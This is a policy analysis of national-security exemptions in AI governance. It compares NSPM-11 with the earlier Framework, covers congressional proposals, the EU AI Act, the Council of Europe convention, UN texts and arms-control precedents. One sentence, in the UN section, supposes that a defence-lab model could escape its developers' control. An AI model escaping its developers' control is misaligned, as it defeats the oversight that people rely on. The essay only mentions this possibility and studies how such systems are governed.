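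Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, sees "more continuity than change". In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he points to the emphasis on a human chain of command and says experts from both parties have long wanted commanders to be responsible for how their forces use AI. He also thinks updating the weapons directive is sensible, given how fast the technology has changed.

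On military command, the texts support Horowitz. The Framework called for a "responsible human chain of command and control", and NSPM-11's fourth pillar is based on the same idea. Both administrations wanted rapid adoption and required testing. NSPM-11 even defines its technical standards more precisely than the Framework did. For example, it defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed.

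But EPIC is right about the specific limits. NSPM-11 contains nothing on nuclear decisions, casualty estimates, immigration rulings, emotion recognition or inferring a person's religion from their face. Its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance adds little to existing law. The Framework also directed agencies to comply with international humanitarian law and human rights law, and to follow a US-sponsored 2023 political declaration on military AI. NSPM-11 requires compliance with "applicable laws" but does not mention international law or human rights.

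The two documents also set different tests. Under the Framework, an agency had to ask whether the software might harm the people it was used to judge and whether those risks outweighed the benefits. NSPM-11 focuses more on whether the system works, resists attack and does what its commander wants. A targeting system could be reliable, secure and fully under control and still be poor at telling civilians from fighters in a region where its makers had little data. A good tester would probably catch this under either document, but only the Framework specifically required an agency to weigh it.

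In the same publication, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, notes a related change. Under Biden, a civilian standards body led voluntary tests of frontier models, whereas under NSPM-11 security agencies run their own tests and make assurance a term of the contract. Nguyen regards this as an attempt to have both speed and safeguards, since the government can neither build these models itself nor do without them. The change gives agencies more leverage over their suppliers, but it also lets the agencies buying military AI decide whether it is good enough.

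The governance policy due in September will largely determine whether EPIC or Horowitz is right. The White House told its drafters to "maximize consistency" with the rules for civilian systems, including M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21 has its own minimum practices for high-impact AI, so the drafters could restore much of what the Framework required if they take the instruction seriously. They could also decide that very little consistency is appropriate. Horowitz, too, asks whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy on responsible AI. On the published texts alone, EPIC has the stronger argument about protections for individuals, and Horowitz about the duties of commanders.

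### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress can make rules that a president cannot rescind alone. It usually does so through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon and often for the intelligence agencies.

Some duties in the act for fiscal year 2026 survived the June rescission. Tech Policy Press reports that section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how their AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. According to Lawfare, other sections order cybersecurity standards for the Pentagon's AI, and those standards will become binding on contractors. The act also created a steering committee, but according to LawAI, Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. These provisions are weaker than the Framework. Section 6602, for instance, requires an agency to evaluate its AI for fairness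 but does not prohibit it from using software that fails the evaluation.

The proposals for fiscal year 2027 go much further. On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft with detailed rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted.

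The draft would write the requirement of appropriate human judgment into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also make the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons a statutory duty and set up a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

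It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That would restore, by statute, a version of the Framework's strictest prohibition. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban AI from nuclear targeting too, but the committee left this out. The committee also chose weaker protections against domestic surveillance than those in several other Democratic bills.

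The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the same bill orders the department to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed". Enforcement could be difficult because the draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to confirm that weapons work against an adapting enemy, and the Arms Control Association notes that the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

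The House Armed Services Committee's FY2027 defense authorization bill included one section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems and another on deploying AI models rapidly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both chambers' bills partly as attempts to check the Pentagon's power to make policy by itself.

Several separate bills would set firmer limits. According to a one-page summary from Senator Slotkin's office (2026), her AI Guardrails Act would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that Gillibrand's bill would bar domestic surveillance of Americans and most fully autonomous weapons.

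Small differences in wording could change which weapons these texts cover. One congressional bill keeps the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. Another covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because the second bill uses "or", a drone that finds targets itself but waits for a person to fire would count as autonomous.

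None of the 2027 proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that, as of mid-October, the House had passed its version but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, so a law will probably follow. It is harder to predict which AI provisions it will include, because negotiators from the two chambers must agree on a single text.

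### How long rules for exempt activity last

The Framework existed for about nineteen months, and its minimum practices were required for only about the last thirteen. One president created it without a vote in Congress, and the next withdrew it in a single sentence in a section on updated guidance. Anyone who accepts an exemption because parallel rules will cover the exempt activity needs to consider how easily a president withdrew these.

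Presidents can change civilian rules too, and Trump replaced M-24-10. But OMB issued M-25-21 as a complete substitute, so agencies always had published rules to follow. For national security systems, the president withdrew the old rules first and ordered new ones for later, and the public may never see the policy that replaces the Framework. An exemption thus makes the rules for exempt activity easier to remove quietly.

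Directive 3000.09 is a partial counterexample. It has lasted fourteen years, through three changes of party in the White House. This may be because the Pentagon issued it rather than a president, and because successive defence secretaries found a settled procedure useful. It also restricts the military less than the Framework did, since it lets the armed forces build autonomous weapons once the right officials have reviewed them. If that is why it survived, rules for exempt activity may last only when the exempt agencies have little objection to them.

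A statute would be harder to undo, because repeal requires both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. Nguyen argues that only Congress can settle who decides what AI may lawfully do for the security services, and wants lawmakers to enact NSPM-11's safeguards and the revised weapons directive. Horowitz warns that parts of the administration may not feel bound by Congress's rules. The Senate's proposed rules concern the Defense Department, so they would do little to constrain the CIA.

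Even a good American statute would leave a large gap for other governments. The Framework regulated how agencies used AI, but it did not limit the size or capabilities of the models they could train or give foreign governments a right to information about those models. The Senate's draft also focuses on use. NSM-25 at least made international AI governance one of its three objectives, whereas the White House now asks the State Department for a strategy for sharing intelligence with allies about foreign AI threats.

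## Whether the exemption has spread from one AI instrument to another

The drafting record of the Council of Europe's convention, the wording of later AI laws, and recent United Nations texts help show whether drafters have copied the exemption from one another.

### How to tell inheritance from coincidence

A text has inherited its exemption from an earlier text if, without the earlier one, it would have had a different exemption or none. Nobody can test this directly, so the evidence has to come from the wording, the timing and what negotiators said.

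Shared wording is good evidence that an exemption has spread from one instrument to another if the words are unusual. The phrase "national security" is weak evidence because any exemption of this kind will probably contain it. If a law outside the EU exempted AI used "with or without modification", as the EU's AI Act does, its drafters would almost certainly have taken the phrase from the Act. A negotiator's citation of the earlier text during the talks, as a reason for the exemption, is even better evidence. A citation made afterwards is weaker because it may only be a convenient defence of the result.

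The same governments pressed for the exemption in both the AI Act and the treaty, but this is weaker evidence that it spread from one to the other. France would presumably want to shield its intelligence service from a treaty even if nobody had proposed an AI Act. The two exemptions would then have a common cause, and removing one would not affect the other.

A country is more likely to have written its exemption independently if it exempted security work from its laws before anyone regulated AI, or if its clause refers to its own statutes and sets different limits on what is exempt. Two texts can also be similar because both drew on an earlier text. The AI Act's clause closely follows one that EU governments had drafted for a privacy law, and several other countries have security exemptions in their privacy laws.

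Even if a government was always going to protect its intelligence service, an earlier law might also influence whether it does so with a scope exclusion or a justified restriction.

### The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention

Slovenia added the national security exclusion to the EU's draft AI Act in November 2021. Seven months later, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) excluded defence but treated national security as a ground for restricting rights. The draft would have given people affected by an AI system rights such as human review of important decisions. Article 8 would have let states restrict those rights by law where this was "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society" for national security and several other purposes.

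The chair of the negotiating committee kept this approach in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) but replaced the list of purposes with "a legitimate public interest". The chair had not copied the EU's exclusion, which by then had been public for more than a year.

In July 2023 the chair went further and left even the defence exclusion out of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under this draft, states could depart from the convention's principles for national security or defence only where their domestic law and international obligations already allowed it. The proposal suggests that the chair did not think the Council's Statute required the convention to exclude defence expressly. It does not show what governments would accept, because the committee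 had not yet discussed it.

Governments were already discussing "a broader carve-out for national security" in June 2023, according to the press report *EU's AI ambitions at risk*. The four competing clauses appeared in the draft of December 2023, days after EU negotiators had settled the AI Act. This order of events is consistent with the draft having inherited the exemption from the Act.

The wording of the four clauses in the Council of Europe's December draft seems to come from older security texts rather than from the AI Act. None of the clauses contains the AI Act's word "exclusively". Their references to "essential" security interests and to measures that a state "determines are necessary" resemble the security exceptions in trade and investment treaties. Two clauses also pair foreign intelligence with counter-intelligence, as the main American executive order on intelligence does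 when it defines the field. The Council keeps states' positions secret, so the wording is only a hint about who wrote the clauses.

The best direct evidence of borrowing is the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (October 2022), a paper on the EU's negotiating mandate for the convention. In it, the Czech Republic, which then chaired the governments' meetings, offered two options. Option B was to keep national security out of the convention, with the AI Act given as the reason, but Option A accepted that the convention would cover national security.

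The mandate that governments adopted in November looks more like Option A. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) states that national security remains each member state's sole responsibility and allows that the talks might fall partly within the states' own powers. Option B had left out both points. However, the EU negotiators' detailed instructions are in a separate addendum, so the decision alone does not show whether those instructions included the request for matching scope.

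Several accounts suggest that the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, tried to match the convention's scope to that of EU law. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the Commission supported excluding AI developed "exclusively" for national security and defence, as EU law does. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the exemptions directly to the Commission's wish to align the convention with EU law. *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, a law firm's commentary in the National Law Review, describes the security exemptions as a victory for the EU. These accounts may rest on the same few press reports.

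Interviews provide some independent support. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the AI Act "guided [EU officials'] entire negotiation posture". Commission officials slowed the talks until they had a mandate, because the AI Act was at a critical stage.

But alignment with the AI Act cannot explain everything the Commission reportedly wanted. The National Law Review lists an exemption for law enforcement among the Commission's demands, yet the AI Act covers law enforcement. The Commission got neither that exemption nor the word "exclusively".

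Matching scopes would also help the EU join the convention without its member states. In a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission argued that the whole convention might fall within the EU's exclusive powers because it overlapped with the AI Act.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (June 2024) states that the scopes of the convention and the AI Act coincide, including the exemptions for national security and defence, and concludes that only the EU should join the convention. This exaggerates the similarity, because the convention's "related to" test is looser than the AI Act's. A year later, governments wrote more cautiously that the scopes coincide "to a large extent".

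That phrase comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), a draft ratification decision. The draft also contains the clearest example of one exemption reinforcing another. It cites the exclusions in both texts and then instructs the Commission to "refrain from discussing or taking any position" on national security AI at meetings of the convention's parties, where the EU hopes to hold 27 votes. If Norway, for example, proposed that parties report which agencies they had exempted, the EU's representative could not support or even discuss the idea.

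The United States was the other dominant negotiator, according to Hoxtell. It had no comprehensive AI law, and its officials did not want the convention to get ahead of domestic policy. American rules for civilian agencies already exempted national security systems, so the United States would probably have wanted a similar clause even without the AI Act. The Commission's pressure may well have helped get the exemption into the convention, but there is little reason to think the convention would have covered intelligence services without that pressure.

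### Later AI laws

Legislators in many countries have studied the AI Act, so later laws are a further test of whether the exemption has spread. The quotations from Korean and Italian law in this table are translations.

| Law or bill | Decisive words | Limits on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI developed and used "solely for national defense or national security purposes" | A presidential decree must specify the exempt AI |
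| Italy: Law 132/2025 | Activities "for national security purposes", and certain defence, cybersecurity and police work | The work must respect constitutional rights |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it in December 2024 | AI developed and used "única e exclusivamente" (solely and exclusively) for national defence | It does not mention national security |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act of 2025 | No exemption | None needed |

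South Korea's clause is the closest to the AI Act's. It covers both defence and national security, and its "solely" has the same effect as the AI Act's "exclusively". The Korean law also regulates AI according to risk, as the AI Act does, so its drafters probably had the European text in mind. Unlike the AI Act, it requires the government to specify by decree which AI is exempt, so an agency cannot rely on its own description of a product.

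The AI clauses in Brazil and South Korea may owe as much to domestic privacy law as to EU law. Brazil's clause resembles the European wording, but similar wording appeared in the country's data protection law of 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. That law exempted data processing carried out exclusively for national defence, state security or public security. South Korea's privacy law, too, had long exempted data collected for national security analysis from most of its rules.

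Italy is the most likely case of inheritance, because its law expressly requires courts and officials to interpret it in conformity with the AI Act. But its legislators did not copy Article 2(3). They defined the exempt work by reference to Italian statutes, including the 2007 law on the intelligence services, and specifically covered work by the national cybersecurity agency. Italy was also among the governments that supported France's demand for the exclusion in the AI Act, so it wanted the exemption in both laws.

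The Italian, Korean and Brazilian parliaments can each legislate for their own army and intelligence service, so limited authority cannot explain their exemptions, as it might partly explain the EU's. If legislators with full authority still choose the exemption, governments with the same authority may well include it in a frontier AI agreement.

Japan's AI law has no national security exemption, but it imposes so few obligations that the military loses nothing by being subject to it. The law promotes AI research and use, calls for companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no penalties. It also describes AI as important for national security.

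China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not mention defence, but they in effect exempt models that the armed forces build for their own use, because they apply to services offered to the public. A search of legislation for only the words "national security" would miss this.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI is an exception. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it contains no general exclusion for military AI. Developers may instead redact parts of the published documents to protect national security. California has no intelligence service to protect and little power over the Pentagon, which may explain why its legislators did not seek a broader exemption. But the law shows that a government can impose duties on frontier developers and protect secrets by limiting what they disclose, without exempting a whole programme.

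The exemption therefore seems to appear where an army or intelligence service would otherwise have duties to obey. It is hard to find a national law that applies strict AI duties in full to the country's own armed forces.

### How the United Nations divided the subject

At the UN, the phrase "non-military domain" has passed from one text to another. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States had drafted. Its preamble limits the resolution to AI systems "in the non-military domain". A resolution that China led in July 2024, on helping poorer countries to develop AI, was also limited to non-military AI. Although the two countries disagree about much of AI policy, neither wanted the Assembly to discuss its weapons under these resolutions.

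In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Compact was an annex to the Pact for the Future, which dealt with military AI separately in its chapter on peace and security. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set up the panel and the Dialogue and restricted both to the non-military domain.

This repetition is normal at the UN, where diplomats reuse language that everyone has already accepted. It is good evidence that the phrase passes from one UN text to another. But the phrase does not come from the AI Act or the convention, and the institutional reason for it is different. The General Assembly assigns disarmament and international security to its First Committee, and governments would not want a forum on digital development to take over that work.

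The UN's limit also excludes less than the European clauses do. A civilian intelligence service is not part of the armed forces, so its AI arguably belongs to the non-military domain. The scientific panel could study how such services use face recognition, which the convention would let governments exclude. Governments may have tolerated this because the panel only writes reports and cannot demand information. The panel would find it harder to study a large model trained in a defence laboratory, even if the model could escape its developers' control in the same way as a commercial one.

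The UN discusses military AI on a separate track. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. It affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, including development, so diplomats on this track could in principle discuss how armed forces train their models.

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in the same week. The country exempted its armed forces from a domestic AI law while asking the world to discuss rules for military AI. A government that exempts its military from civilian rules may still accept other rules, but want its defence and foreign ministries to handle the subject in a different forum.

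*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions as a new forum for governing military uses of AI. The forum has been slow to produce anything. Governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI, which could not adopt binding rules.

Campaigners also raised the dispute over exemptions there. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) urged states at the meeting not to use "defence" or "national security" as a "blanket justification to bypass regulation". It also called on them to show that each military AI system is lawful, necessary and proportionate and has independent oversight. Human rights groups had made much the same demand of the Council of Europe. The move to a military forum had not settled whether governments must justify what they do.

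### The autonomous weapons talks of 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Nobody can exempt military AI from these talks because it is their subject, so a government that wants to keep its freedom of action has to weaken the rules themselves.

The United States and Russia reportedly removed safeguards from a draft U.N. agreement in early September 2026. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, describes about 15 hours of closed-door negotiation. The two delegations removed wording that required systems to be "predictable" and "reliable", a duty to consider ethics when using the weapons the draft covers, and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Each brought about ten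 lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller countries struggled to keep up.

The account relies on three sources and documents the Post reviewed, and neither government responded to the Post's questions. The critics it quotes campaign for a treaty. A supporter of a less restrictive text could argue that international law already limits these weapons, or that no one can define "predictable" precisely enough. Still, a human check on targets is a concrete safeguard, and removing it gives commanders more freedom.

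The draft was not legally binding either. Governments were due to return to Geneva in November to discuss whether the talks could lead to a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, told the Post that the United States and Russia could block significant progress even if most states wanted it.

Russia's part in this is hard to explain by inheritance. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, before negotiations on the AI convention began, and the AI Act does not bind the Russian state. Neither Russia nor the United States needed a European precedent to resist limits on its military. The United States sent Pentagon officials "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy", in the words of Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch.

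### Which explanation fits best

Governments' common interest in protecting their security services explains more of these exemptions than inheritance from one instrument to another. Governments with different laws, in different forums, have protected those services in different words, and some did so in privacy law before anyone had regulated AI. Inheritance is clearest within a single institution, as when EU governments reused their privacy clause or UN diplomats repeated the phrase "non-military domain". Between institutions, the best evidence of inheritance is the Commission's effort to match the convention to the AI Act, though the negotiators still settled on different wording.

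Inheritance may have had more influence on the form of the exemption. The convention's first drafts treated national security as a ground for justified restrictions, as European human rights law does. Governments changed this to something close to an exclusion from the convention's scope only after the EU had chosen that form for the AI Act. The AI Act may have made the broader clause seem normal, although American practice could have had the same effect.

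The chair of the convention's negotiations began with roughly the clause that human rights groups wanted, but governments replaced it. Better precedents would therefore help a frontier agreement less than reformers might hope. A model clause would be useful mainly if governments were willing to accept some outside scrutiny and needed wording for it.

Whether a frontier agreement exempts national security may depend more on where it is negotiated than on the earlier texts. If governments negotiated it in the UN's Global Dialogue, the forum's mandate would keep military programmes off the agenda from the start. If their foreign and defence ministries negotiated it elsewhere, they would have to decide for themselves whether to cover those programmes. EU governments have kept that option open. The same draft decision that tells the Commission not to discuss national security under the convention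 also says that, for any future AI agreement, the EU and its members should assess afresh who has the power to negotiate what.

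## How older treaties have treated military activity

Some treaties on dual-use technology exempt armed forces, while others have opened military bases to foreign inspectors. Negotiators of a frontier AI agreement could follow either example, so it matters why the treaties differ.

### Warships and pollution at sea

The 1973 International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) restricts what ships may discharge, including oil, sewage and garbage. Article 3(3) exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other state ships on non-commercial service. Each government must still ensure that these ships act consistently with the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable", using measures that don't impair their operations.

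Article 3(3) of MARPOL excludes warships from the convention and gives their governments only a weak duty to make them follow its rules where practicable. If a tanker illegally pumps oily water into the sea, officials at its next port can inspect it and collect evidence, but no foreign official may board a destroyer that does the same. The destroyer's own government decides whether keeping the oil on board would have been practicable.

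The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention obliges states to protect and preserve the marine environment (United Nations, 1982, Article 192). Article 236 exempts warships from the convention's environmental provisions in almost the same words as MARPOL, and also exempts state aircraft. The rest of the convention still binds navies. Under Article 31, for example, a state is responsible for damage its warship causes to a coastal state by breaking the rules on passage.

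Governments had a legal reason to exempt warships from the environmental rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982). A warship is immune from the authority of every state but its own, and the exemption, Article 236, is headed "Sovereign immunity". But negotiators have also copied the clause from one treaty to another. A 1954 treaty on oil pollution had already exempted naval ships, and similar clauses appear in the treaties on toxic hull paint (2001), ballast water (2004) and biodiversity on the high seas (2023).

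The weak duty has had some effect. Navies had a reason to install sewage treatment equipment, even though it competed with weapons for money, because discharging sewage in the foreign ports they wanted to visit could cause a diplomatic incident. Domestic law can also narrow an exemption that a treaty allows. In 1987 the US Congress applied MARPOL's garbage rules to the navy, though it later extended the deadlines.

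### Military fuel under the climate treaties

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol exempted only some military emissions, although campaigners often say that it exempted the military altogether. Governments put the exemption in decision 2/CP.3, which they adopted alongside the protocol; the protocol itself does not mention armed forces. Paragraph 5 of the decision excluded emissions from multilateral operations in accordance with the UN Charter from national totals, and paragraph 4 excluded those from fuel for international shipping and aviation in general. Fuel that an army burned in its barracks or on exercises at home still counted towards the national target.

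American negotiators had worked with the Pentagon to get this result. Their leader, Stuart Eizenstat, told the Senate in 1998 that they had obtained everything the military considered necessary. Congress nevertheless passed a law that year to stop the protocol from restricting the armed forces. The United States had wanted the exemption more than any other country, but it never ratified the protocol, even though other governments had accepted the exemption.

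The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no military exemption, but it also imposes fewer obligations. Under Article 4, each country chooses its own target and can decide whether military emissions count towards it. Article 13 requires each party to report its national emissions, but the reporting rules still separate emissions from multilateral operations from national totals and let governments merge figures to protect military information. The change from Kyoto therefore did little to reveal how much fuel each country's armed forces use. The United States, whose armed forces use more fuel than any others, left the agreement in January 2026.

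Two research groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that the world's armed forces cause about 5.5% of greenhouse gas emissions. They had to extrapolate from a few countries, so the figure is rough. If it is about right, a climate treaty could achieve most of its purpose without covering armed forces.

### Nuclear material for submarines

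The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows some military uses of nuclear technology. Article II bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Article III requires those members to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty allows submarine reactors because they are not explosives, but some submarines run on uranium that is also suitable for bombs.

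The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, deals with this in paragraph 14. According to the text reproduced by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, a state that wants to use nuclear material for a permitted military activity must:

- tell the agency about the activity, and make clear that it does not conflict with any promise to use the material only peacefully
- make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons or other explosives while safeguards are suspended
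- agree with the agency on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply
- keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards

Safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It involves no "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

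Under Paragraph 14, therefore, the state still may not build a bomb, but the usual inspections of the material stop for a time. For a submarine reactor, that could be decades.

The governments that negotiated INFCIRC/153 in 1970 and 1971 had a stricter precedent in the IAEA's 1956 Statute, which told the agency to ensure, as far as it could, that its assistance did not "further any military purpose". The agency's older safeguards document, reprinted in IAEA (2026), repeats that phrase, which would have ruled out nuclear-powered submarines. The negotiators kept the rule against military use for projects the agency had assisted, but prohibited only nuclear explosives for everything else. Some of the governments, including Italy and the Netherlands, had been interested in naval reactors.

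No state has yet completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but abandoned the plan. The first real test is Australia, which will obtain nuclear-powered submarines that carry no nuclear weapons through AUKUS, the partnership it formed with the United Kingdom and the United States in 2021. Paragraph 14 appears in Australia's safeguards agreement as Article 14.

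The IAEA's report on Australia, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), describes what the two sides are negotiating: what notice Australia must give and what inspectors may verify before the fuel enters the arrangement, how long the arrangement will last, and when normal safeguards will resume. Inspectors have already visited a naval base and the planned construction site, and have taken environmental samples. Australia has also offered voluntary measures, so the agency may get more access than paragraph 14 requires.

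Australia, Britain and America have agreed to terms that make the exemption harder to use. Their treaty allows Britain and America to transfer nuclear material to Australia only after Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA, according to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna. In the mission's *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a joint statement of November 2025, the three partners said the agency should remain able to confirm that Australia has diverted no declared material and has no undeclared nuclear activities.

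Critics think this cannot make the plan safe. A 2025 circular on the IAEA website objects that two nuclear-armed states would, for the first time, transfer large amounts of weapon-grade uranium outside safeguards to a state without nuclear weapons. China has repeatedly raised the matter at the agency's Board of Governors. The British representative, Sonia Farrey, replied that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the Board will see the arrangement once Australia and the agency have agreed on it (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026).

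Farrey reads the text of INFCIRC/153 correctly, but the critics are right that nobody has tried it on this scale. Australia and the IAEA still had no agreement in September 2026, after five years of talks.

Brazil's case differs somewhat because it is designing its own submarine and will make the fuel in plants already under safeguards. Article 13 of its agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint inspection agency provides for "special procedures" for submarine fuel, whereas Australia's agreement refers to the "non-application" of safeguards. Brazil (2022) told an NPT conference that it had proposed such procedures in May 2022.

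The agency responded with measures designed to protect Brazil's secrets while showing that no fuel had gone into weapons. The IAEA's companion report on Brazil, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), says that in September 2024 the parties tested one procedure, at a prototype reactor on land, that let inspectors verify the reactor's design without seeing sensitive details. Brazil had not yet concluded an arrangement either, and the agency expected the talks to continue "for the foreseeable future".

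PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021) reports a warning by Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, that AUKUS could set a precedent. South Korea announced its own submarine project in May 2026, and by September it had formally asked to begin talks under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement for* (2026). The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026) reports that it plans to use uranium enriched to below 20%, which is much less useful for weapons than the fuel Australia will receive. South Korea had wanted nuclear submarines for years before AUKUS, but the exemption, which nobody had used for half a century, became easier to invoke once a respected government had done so.

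The five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons have a much larger exemption. They accept inspections voluntarily, and Britain and the United States can exclude sites for national security reasons. States without nuclear weapons, by contrast, have agreed to accept safeguards on all material in their peaceful activities, as the preamble to Britain's safeguards agreement recalls (UK government, 2018).

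### Chemical weapons and managed access

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* of 1993 has no military exemption. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, has sent inspectors to army depots in the United States and Russia to watch the two countries destroy the world's largest declared stockpiles.

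The Chemical Weapons Convention still lets armed forces use toxic chemicals for some purposes. Article 2(9), as reproduced by India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, permits uses that include protection against chemical weapons and military purposes "not connected with the use of chemical weapons". An army may therefore make rocket fuel from a toxic chemical, but it may not put the chemical in a shell to poison people. The rule depends on the purpose of the work, as in the EU's AI Act, but under this treaty inspectors can check the purpose.

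Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, including a secret military laboratory. The rules are in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, which is as binding as the articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the host protect unrelated secrets while they check compliance. Several proposals would adapt this method to AI.

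Suppose a government suspects its neighbour of making nerve agent at a base that designs missiles. Under FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the government sends the inspectorate the location and its reasons for suspicion. The neighbour learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land and must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. No inspector may be a citizen of either state.

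The neighbour could try to move the evidence in the meantime, so within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country it must start recording all vehicles that leave the base. Once at the site, inspectors can photograph the exits and look into departing vehicles, though they may not search people or their private cars. They can also take air, soil and waste water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the base.

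The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see inside, and entry must begin within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. Paragraph 48 allows the host to remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The host can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random rather than visit them all. It can limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their traces are present, so the inspectors would learn whether the base had handled nerve agent but not what fuel its missiles use.

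Paragraph 41 gives the host a right to take measures "necessary to protect national security". The host cannot use that right to hide a violation, and if it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may therefore restrict how inspectors work on national security grounds, but the base remains subject to the treaty.

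The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for covering secret military programmes, but no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since it took effect in 1997. Governments may have feared that a clean result would embarrass them, or that the accused state would request an inspection in return. Most experience comes from routine inspections of sites that states had declared themselves.

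A government can also weaken a treaty's inspections by withholding money, even if the text contains no exemption. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. The OPCW may have to suspend work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

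### How an exemption returned through American law

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed a law to carry it out the next year. FAS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) lists section 307, on national security, among the law's sections on inspections. Govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* reproduces it as section 6727 of the US Code. Under this section, the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests.

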